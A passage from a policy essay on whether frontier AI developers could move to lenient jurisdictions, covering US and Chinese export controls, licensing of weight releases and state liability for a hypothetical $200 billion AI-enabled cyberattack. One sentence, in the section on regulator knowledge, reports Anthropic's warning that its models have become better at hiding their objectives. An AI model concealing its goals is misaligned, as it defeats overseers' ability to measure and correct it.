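The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as small cities, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A country the size of Nauru could not power one. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models what makes a country attractive for data centres and finds that the speed of getting power matters most, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives. A typical tax haven therefore has little to offer a frontier developer, but a Gulf state with energy and capital may have a lot. The Carnegie Endowment (2026)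 calls the American lead "fragile" because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are slowing construction at home.

### The case that developers will move

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) compares AI with offshore finance, where owners hide assets behind trusts and shell companies in several countries. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to use a model without safeguards to sway an election in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda could license the algorithm from Ireland, buy data from a country with weak privacy laws, lease a data centre in Brazil and send the profits to Guernsey. Each government would see only part of the operation. Shipowners use flags of convenience in a similar way even though ships are easy to track, so Nussbaum expects regulators to have more trouble with software.

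Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*), so they can move their training by renting computers elsewhere. But they have few large providers to choose from. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Governments also compete for AI business. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that they use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, and that companies try to capture those rules. Companies can exploit differences between national rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move their work to another, but it gives no example of a frontier developer doing so.

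The start-up Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore, though not to escape safety rules. The move let it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending technology and capital abroad (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Manus could move easily because it builds no model of its own and runs its agent on other companies' models.

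Even so, Manus did not escape Chinese control. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, and in April 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the deal. Gordon (2026) reports in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that the Chinese government had also barred Manus's two founders from leaving the country. Gordon suggests that Chinese founders may now set up abroad from the start, which would give Beijing less control over them.

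### The case that they cannot leave

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a post by an AI safety organisation, starts from what a company would have to take with it. If it kept using American cloud providers, Washington could still put pressure on it. A real escape would mean moving its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including model weights. Redwood argues that the president could block most of this without asking Congress:

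- Chips fall under US export controls, and taking them out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreign interests, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. This could stop the transfer of money and weights.
- The government could make chip manufacturers cut off a company that had left, by threatening their own access to American equipment and software.

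The last of these would be hard to get around, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026)).

Redwood also thinks a secret move would be nearly impossible. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier company would need to move millions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought China the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips in total through 2025. Individual employees could still leave, but Redwood doubts they would remember enough to compete with their former companies. It concludes that developers can't credibly threaten to leave when they bargain over regulation.

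The argument depends on the government wanting to stop developers from leaving. Redwood compares a sudden departure to the defence company Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and is probably right that the reaction would be fierce. A gradual shift might attract less attention. Stanford HAI reports that global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, chips not yet installed will make up about 70 per cent of capacity a year from now. A developer could keep its American headquarters while putting much of its new capacity in the Gulf.

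Redwood expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but the US government encourages some exports of AI infrastructure. In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited American consortia to propose exports of complete AI systems, including the infrastructure. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes this as part of a dual approach, alongside tighter review of advanced chip exports. The US government can therefore influence how much capacity goes abroad, but it may not always choose to keep it at home.

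### How the two governments have used export controls

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the flaw was too narrow to justify a recall. The government lifted the restrictions less than three weeks after the order (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

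The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order novel in two respects. The department had apparently never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote access as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view. A bill in Congress would grant the power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Redwood's argument is legally stronger because it rests mainly on moving chips and money.

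The June order also affects how other countries might judge American supervision. California's SB 53 gives officials no power to halt the use of a model, but the federal government came close to doing so within a day by using export law. After that, it could hardly tell other states that it had no way to stop a dangerous model. However, the order did not stop training, and a court may yet find that it exceeded the department's authority.

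China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would apply when a company deploys a model overseas that contains restricted technology, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The American order had covered such remote access. The draft would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

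Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry's stated aims include preventing misuse and "improper proliferation" of technology. Consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. A Chinese developer with restricted technology would need permission to take its models abroad, even though the draft is not aimed at companies that emigrate.

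### Moving a company, a training run or a model

The two cases mostly concern different kinds of company. Nussbaum's imaginary firm needs one usable model and a political client, while Redwood has in mind developers that need millions of chips. Nussbaum accepted in 2023 that the most effective systems belonged to large firms with much to lose, but expected models to become smaller and spread. Stanford HAI provides some evidence for this, reporting that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which is nearly 90 times smaller than Grok 4, achieves comparable results on several benchmarks. A small offshore company may therefore have, within a few years, an ability that requires a frontier data centre today.

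Nussbaum and Redwood also differ over how much one government controls. The firm Nussbaum describes can spread its work over countries that cannot easily coordinate. Redwood's argument works because a frontier developer's chips, banks and investors are mostly within a single government's reach. So how easily a developer can escape a government's control depends on what it is trying to move.

| What moves | How difficult is it? | Who can still supervise? |
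|---|---|---|
| A frontier company | Very difficult if its government objects | The old home state, as long as the company depends on its chips or banks |
| A training run | Easier, if suitable chips are for rent abroad | The host state and the developer's own state |
| Unpublished weights | Easy to copy, but a government can forbid it | Any state with power over the company that holds the copy |
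| Published weights | Anyone can download them | Each state over users in its own territory, but nobody over use as a whole |

A lenient state will probably matter first for training runs, because it would only have to rent out computers. Epoch AI notes that US export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud computing outside China, with some restrictions on users and purposes. A Chinese developer can therefore train abroad on chips it could not lawfully import. The Chinese draft would also simplify licensing for companies that run their own computing centres overseas. This is another reason to make the developer's own state responsible for training runs abroad.

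Unpublished weights are easy to copy, but Redwood points out that a highly capable system would look suspicious if nobody had seen the training run behind it. A January 2025 rule extended US export controls to model weights, but Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration has a policy of not enforcing it.

### A duty before release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the state that licensed the developer can no longer supervise how people use the model. Users can copy it, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. The developer has no customer accounts to suspend and no records of use for officials to inspect. China's draft reflects this limit by exempting technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

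A state with a duty to act before publication could require a separate licence to publish a model's weights. This licence would be stricter than the one for offering the same model online, because a developer can withdraw an online service but not published weights. The developer might have to test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. It might also have to offer the model online for several months first, so that officials could see how people misused it while they could still order the developer to stop.

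Due diligence would then depend on what the state knew, or should have found out, by the release date. If officials had allowed publication against their own testers' advice, the state could not defend itself by arguing that it had no control over the users.

China could add such a duty to a procedure it already has. On 22 October 2026, a social media account affiliated with its state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026)). Officials learn through registration that a model is about to leave the country, but registration alone does not require them to test whether the model could endanger people elsewhere. The procedure could be made stricter. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that the options under discussion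 earlier in 2026 ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China.

The duty should apply to the developer and its affiliates wherever they publish model weights. If it applied only within the licensing state's territory, an affiliate in a lenient country could release the weights on the group's behalf, and people everywhere could download them. A small state of convenience could therefore do serious damage, because publishing weights requires no large data centre and almost no local staff.

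### States that are unwilling rather than unable

The doubts about Nauru and Tonga concerned capacity. The United States and China can afford as many inspectors as they like, but they have a lot to lose from slowing their developers down. The Carnegie Endowment expects America's largest technology companies to spend around $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 per cent of the country's GDP. A government that relies on this spending for growth has a conflict of interest much like Nauru's, but far larger.

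If Redwood is right, strict rules would not drive developers out of the United States, so the fear of losing them is a poor reason for leniency. Rivalry gives governments a better reason, because even if every developer stayed, Washington could still relax its rules for fear that Chinese developers would catch up. The current US lead in computing power suggests that Washington has some room to be strict, though officials may disagree. Gordon quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wrote that the real danger was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

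Both governments are willing to control AI to some extent. The June order and the October draft are forceful measures, but they protect national security, and neither government has accepted a general duty to protect other countries from its developers. The two have made a small start on cooperation. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. The channel could carry the warnings that a sponsorship duty would depend on.

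### Which rules would help?

Equal duties do little to help a poor country that lacks inspectors, but they would prevent a powerful state from claiming special treatment. Failures by the United States or China might also be easier to prove than Nauru's, since neither could plead a lack of expertise. But a powerful state can stay outside a treaty, as the United States has done with UNCLOS.

Co-sponsorship by the controlling state is most useful when a company operates through a subsidiary in a country that cannot supervise it. The parent company's home state would have to use its own officials and answer for their failures. On the seabed, this might have brought in Canada alongside Nauru and Tonga. With frontier AI, the controlling state will usually be the United States or China, so co-sponsorship adds little if that state is unwilling to regulate. A willing host state could then be more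 useful, because it could refuse to allow a training run without tests. Its influence would be limited as long as American developers could find enough computers at home.

Small states with one or two data centres could share inspectors and testing laboratories. In a related proposal, United Nations University calls for countries with limited regulatory capacity to rely on international technical standards, and for governments to recognise each other's core safety standards. Developers would keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored their models.

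The International Seabed Authority accepted Tonga's certificate as proof that Tonga controlled its contractor. Mutual recognition of AI certificates would have the same weakness, because a developer could go to the most lenient certifier and use its certificate in every participating country. A shared inspectorate would have to check the work behind the certificates.

Pooling would not change the behaviour of a great power that has its own laboratories and chooses not to act on their results. Other countries would have to press it to act, mainly by restricting access to their markets. Lancieri thinks countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but that the high stakes will also push governments towards isolation. A club with enough customers might not need the great power's consent. Nussbaum recalls that OpenAI temporarily cut off ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions,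 so a foreign regulator can sometimes change what a developer does without help from the developer's own government.

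## Could state liability deter or compensate for harm from AI?

State liability could make a wealthy government supervise its AI developers more carefully, but it would seldom compensate the victims of a very large accident. Under the Chamber's rule, a state pays only if a claimant proves that the state's own failure caused the damage. This causal link is even harder to prove for software than for mining waste, and a small state could not pay for such a large accident even if the claimant proved it.

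### A $200 billion accident

Suppose a developer breaches its licence by putting a model online after its own tests showed that users could get round a safeguard against cyberattacks. Criminals then use the model to shut down power and payment networks in six countries, causing $200 billion of damage. The developer can pay $20 billion, including its insurance, which leaves $180 billion unpaid.

The figures are invented, but a leading developer might well be unable to pay more. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power when it published its prospectus for selling shares in October 2026. After such an accident, suppliers would compete with victims for the company's money, and new investors would be scarce. Even if victims could collect all $131 billion, $69 billion would remain unpaid.

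Insurance would add very little. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter put the figure much lower. $300 million is 0.15 per cent of the damage in the example.

The table applies the Chamber's rule to two possible licensing states, assuming that the developer pays first.

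| Facts | State owes | Unpaid if the United States is the licensing state | Unpaid if Nauru is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state was diligent | Nothing | $180 billion | $180 billion |
| The state was negligent, and this caused all the damage | $180 billion | Nothing | Nearly $180 billion |
| The state was negligent, but nobody can prove that this caused the damage | Nothing | $180 billion | $180 billion |

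The United States could pay $180 billion. Its federal government took in $5.40 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), so the sum is 3.3 per cent of its annual revenue. Borrowing the money would have increased that year's deficit by about 9 per cent.

Nauru could not pay the debt. The Republic of Nauru's *Supplementary Estimates of Expenditure 2025-26* (2025) put the government's expected revenue at 378.6 million Australian dollars. Even if an Australian dollar were worth as much as a US dollar, the debt would equal about 475 years of that revenue.

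If Nauru had licensed an American company's subsidiary, co-sponsorship by the United States would help victims far more than a stricter duty on Nauru. Under the 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, co-sponsors are jointly and severally liable, so if both governments' failures had caused the damage, claimants could demand the full $180 billion from the United States.

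### How much would liability deter?

A government that expects to lose in court has a financial reason to supervise. The strength of that reason depends on how likely an accident is and how likely claimants are to prove their case. Suppose lax supervision raises the yearly probability of the $200 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected cost to victims, after the developer's payment, rises by $1.8 billion a year. If claimants could prove their case only one time in ten, the government's expected cost would rise by only $180 million a year. It would then have too little reason to spend on inspectors, even if it could easily afford them.

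Nauru could not pay a $1 billion judgment or a $180 billion one, so liability would give it no extra reason to guard against the largest accidents.

Governments also have reasons apart from the courts to prevent accidents, since their own citizens may be among the victims. Liability matters most for damage abroad, because foreign victims cannot vote the government out.

### Proving that lax supervision caused the harm

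Causation in international law usually has two parts, according to a post on AI and cyber operations by Marques, a researcher in cybersecurity law. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" that conduct. It is a legal cause if its link to the harm was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility.

Factual causation would be the harder of the two for AI. The claimants would have to show both that a competent regulator would have stopped the release and that the criminals would not have used another model. If a rival developer had a similar model on the market, the licensing state could argue that the attack would have happened anyway. A seabed sponsor rarely has this defence, because only one contractor works at each site.

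Legal causation is difficult to establish because the criminals chose to attack. Marques argues that well-documented ways of manipulating AI systems are foreseeable, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented ones might break the chain of causation. That argument concerns states that use AI in their own operations, whereas a licensing state is further from the harm, since it neither built the model nor attacked anyone. Still, it could hardly call the attack unforeseeable if the developer had sent it the test results. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point to a similar rule in nuclear law, under which operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties.

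### Tracing harm through users and modified models

Many companies build products on models that others trained, so a model's developer may be several steps away from the damage. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm is the obvious defendant. The law has not settled whether the American developer is liable too, and a claim against the developer's government would be even weaker.

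If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer's records may show which account was used to plan an attack and what the model contributed. But if criminals downloaded the model and changed it, investigators might not even be able to identify which model they started with.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would remove some of this difficulty. It would make every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" liable for the whole damage and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving any version of it. The bill covers only those who have carried out very large training runs, provisionally above 10²⁶ operations, so it would not apply to a small firm that removed the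 safeguards. Victims could still sue that firm under other laws.

An AI treaty could use the same chain to identify which licensing states might be liable for a modified model. It would have to specify whether a state's duty ended when another company changed the model, because the Chamber's rule makes each state liable only for its own failure to meet its duties.

### What did the regulator know?

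The best evidence against a licensing state would be in its own files. A memo from officials who had advised against releasing the model might settle the case, but the state could refuse to hand it over, citing national security or trade secrecy. Some refusals would be reasonable, because the files might reveal how to bypass the model's safeguards.

Both sides could draw some support from *Corfu Channel*. The International Court of Justice let the United Kingdom rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of its territory. But when the United Kingdom withheld naval orders as secret, the Court drew no inference from the refusal. A licensing state that withheld a file could cite that second ruling.

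Full disclosure might not settle the matter either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure the models' alignment "may decline as a result". If a developer cannot tell what its model is likely to do, its government can plausibly say it did not know either.

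### Rules that would make proof easier

Reversing the burden of proof would be the most powerful change, because a negligent state would have to show that its failure did not cause the damage. In the example, the United States would owe $180 billion whenever the evidence was unclear. Governments would resist this because they could owe enormous sums for damage their negligence had not caused. The European Union could not agree even on a milder rule for companies. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, but Kierans and colleagues note that the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

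A presumption would have a better chance if it applied only when the state had failed to keep required records or refused to show them to the judges. A government could then protect itself by keeping good records and disclosing them. Kierans and colleagues make a similar argument about companies. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that nuclear operators can substantially reduce their liability by keeping thorough records of how they manage risk.

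Mandatory logs would help investigators trace an attack to a particular model and user. States would have to agree on how long developers must keep the logs and who may read them, which would be hard because the logs contain customers' private and commercial information. The logs would also be useless for most downloaded models.

Incident reports would help show what the regulator knew and when. California's SB 53 already requires developers to send such reports to state officials, but a treaty would need a copy held internationally, and governments would not want rivals to read about weaknesses in their companies' models. A state could instead deposit only a digital fingerprint of each report, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would let judges check later that nobody had altered the report. States would give up little secrecy, although they would still have to show the judges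 the report itself.

Governments might respond to reporting rules by trying not to receive bad news. A state that fails to collect a required report should therefore be in breach of the treaty, and be judged as if it had read the report.

### Nuclear and space law

Nuclear liability treaties avoid most disputes about fault by making the operator of a nuclear plant liable whoever was to blame. Victims bring all their claims against that operator, which must have insurance. Tran describes three layers of compensation under the Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together. The total is €1.5 billion, about 1 per cent of the damage in the AI example.

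The United States adopted a similar system in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Tran, operators at first bought private insurance of $50–65 million, and the federal government guaranteed a further amount. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could bankrupt them, and the government refused to accept unlimited liability. The cap on liability therefore helped create the industry. Frontier AI developers are already investing heavily without a cap, so a government that offered them one should demand something in return, such as compulsory insurance.

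Nuclear law also places liability on a company that is easy to identify. Tran doubts that AI has an equivalent, because many small firms contribute to a finished product and could not pay for a catastrophe. For frontier models, the original developer is the best candidate for liability, since it is usually the richest company involved and can test the model before anyone else uses it.

The 1972 Space Liability Convention goes much further than the 2011 opinion. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, even if it took every precaution and a private company carried out the launch. This liability has no upper limit. For damage in space, the state is liable only if it or its people were at fault. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada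 claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million.

The table compares what these designs would pay if they applied to the AI accident.

| Design | Who pays | Must claimants prove fault? | Amount towards the $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2011 opinion | The developer, and its state if the state was negligent | Yes, against the state | $20 billion, or all of it if the claim against a rich state succeeds |
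| Paris Convention | The operator's insurance, then one state, then several | No | About 1 per cent at the minimum levels |
| Space Liability Convention | The state | No | All damage of the kinds it covers, if the state can pay |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Developers | No | $20 billion |

The space rule looks best for victims, but it covers death, injury and property damage, so it might exclude the profits that businesses lost while payment networks were down. It also suits satellites better than AI models, because debris can usually be traced to one launch.

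Under absolute liability, a state must pay for harm even if it supervised diligently. It still benefits from preventing accidents, but not from proving its diligence. It therefore has less reason to keep records that would expose its mistakes, but also less to lose by disclosing those mistakes.

### Strict liability for developers

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, a developer would be strictly liable for a catastrophe and could not argue that the model had acted on its own. A catastrophe would include:

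- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within a year

Foreign victims could apparently sue as well, because the bill would apply whenever the model was available in the state that had passed it. A licensing state that adopted the bill would therefore meet much of its duty to give victims a way to seek compensation.

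Under strict liability, the victims in the example would win more easily but still receive only $20 billion. Strict liability would not increase the developer's assets, and the bill requires no insurance and creates no fund. The bill's first finding is that no individual victim or user of a model can absorb or insure against these losses, and the same is probably true of developers. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

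Insurers seem to agree. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, said in 2025 that the industry did not have enough capacity to cover model providers. S&P Global reports that insurers have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for claims over the use of AI. Some developers have considered insuring themselves with investors' money, according to EconoFact. Setting money aside in a separate company might protect it from other creditors but would not add to what the developer already owns.

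A law requiring full insurance could therefore amount to a ban on frontier development. A more workable rule would require as much coverage as insurers were willing to sell and raise the amount as the market grew.

### A compensation fund

Several developers or states could share the remaining loss through a fund. Tran points to the no-fault scheme for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines supplied through Covax, the international vaccine programme. Victims did not have to sue a manufacturer, and the scheme worked even in countries with weak courts. A similar fund would avoid most problems of proof in AI cases, although it would still have to decide whether a model had contributed to the harm.

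An AI fund would grow slowly compared with the possible damage. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American companies to spend $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. A 1 per cent levy on that spending would raise $6.7 billion, so the fund could cover a $5 billion accident within its first year. At that rate, it would need about 27 years to reach $180 billion, ignoring interest and growth.

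Developers could also agree to pay after an accident instead of before it. American nuclear law has required this of reactor owners since 1975, so an accident at one plant costs them all money. For AI developers, a $180 billion payout spread over ten years would total $18 billion a year between them. Sharing the cost would give each company a reason to watch its rivals' safety, but careful companies would pay for accidents caused by careless ones, and an accident that ended demand for AI could bankrupt them all.

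Taxpayers could guarantee the rest. Tran's main objection is that the public would bear the losses while companies kept the profits, and that developers might take more risks as a result. The objection is weaker where governments help develop or deploy the models, or benefit directly from them. In exchange for a guarantee, a government could charge developers a fee that rose with the risk of their models. Tran does not propose a particular fund, partly because rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement difficult.

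### Who would judge a licensing state?

A state that joins UNCLOS gains the right to sponsor seabed miners and must also accept the Chamber's jurisdiction over seabed disputes. No treaty gives any court similar jurisdiction over AI, and the two states with the most important developers do not accept the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew its acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force.

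National courts would not fill the gap. A victim who sued the American government abroad would usually fail because of state immunity, and the main US law that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. Victims could sue the developer in an American court, but they would still not recover the $180 billion it could not pay.

An AI treaty could copy UNCLOS and require members to accept a court's jurisdiction. This would give claimants the most protection but might keep the most important states out. The Space Liability Convention has a weaker procedure. If diplomacy fails, either state can ask for a claims commission with one member from each side and a jointly chosen chair. The commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed that it will be. Otherwise, it is a recommendation. For AI, even a recommendation could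 be useful, because the commission would publish its findings on whether the regulator had ignored a warning.

### Would powerful states accept liability?

Powerful states have good reasons to refuse liability. Frontier AI is central to their economies and armed forces, and a foreign claimant could demand secret files as well as money. Tran expects that rivalry could lead states to let other countries bear the harm, and a government that already hosts the leading developers gains little from promising to compensate foreigners.

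Such states sometimes accept much more liability than the 2011 opinion requires, as they did in the 1972 Space Liability Convention. The United States, Russia and China are all parties, and each is absolutely liable for damage on the ground from private launches as well as its own. But governments carried out nearly all launches at the time, the likely damage was small compared with their budgets, and the United States and the Soviet Union were exposed to each other's accidents. The last condition also holds for AI, since an American model could harm China and a Chinese model could harm the United States, but the possible damage is far larger.

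Governments could accept a fault-based duty more easily because they could largely control their own exposure. If a government inspected its developers, acted on warnings and kept records, it would owe nothing for an accident that happened anyway. China sponsors seabed contractors and has therefore already accepted this rule in another field. This argument has some force, but a government may still distrust the judges who decide whether it was diligent, especially when $180 billion depends on their decision.

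A cap could reduce that fear. If each state's liability for one accident were capped at 1 per cent of its annual revenue, the United States would owe at most $54 billion and Nauru about 3.8 million Australian dollars. Both governments could pay these sums, though it would hurt. In the American case, however, victims would still be $126 billion short. States would be accepting less compensation for a treaty that more of them might sign, so the treaty would also have to require developers to carry insurance and contribute to a fund.
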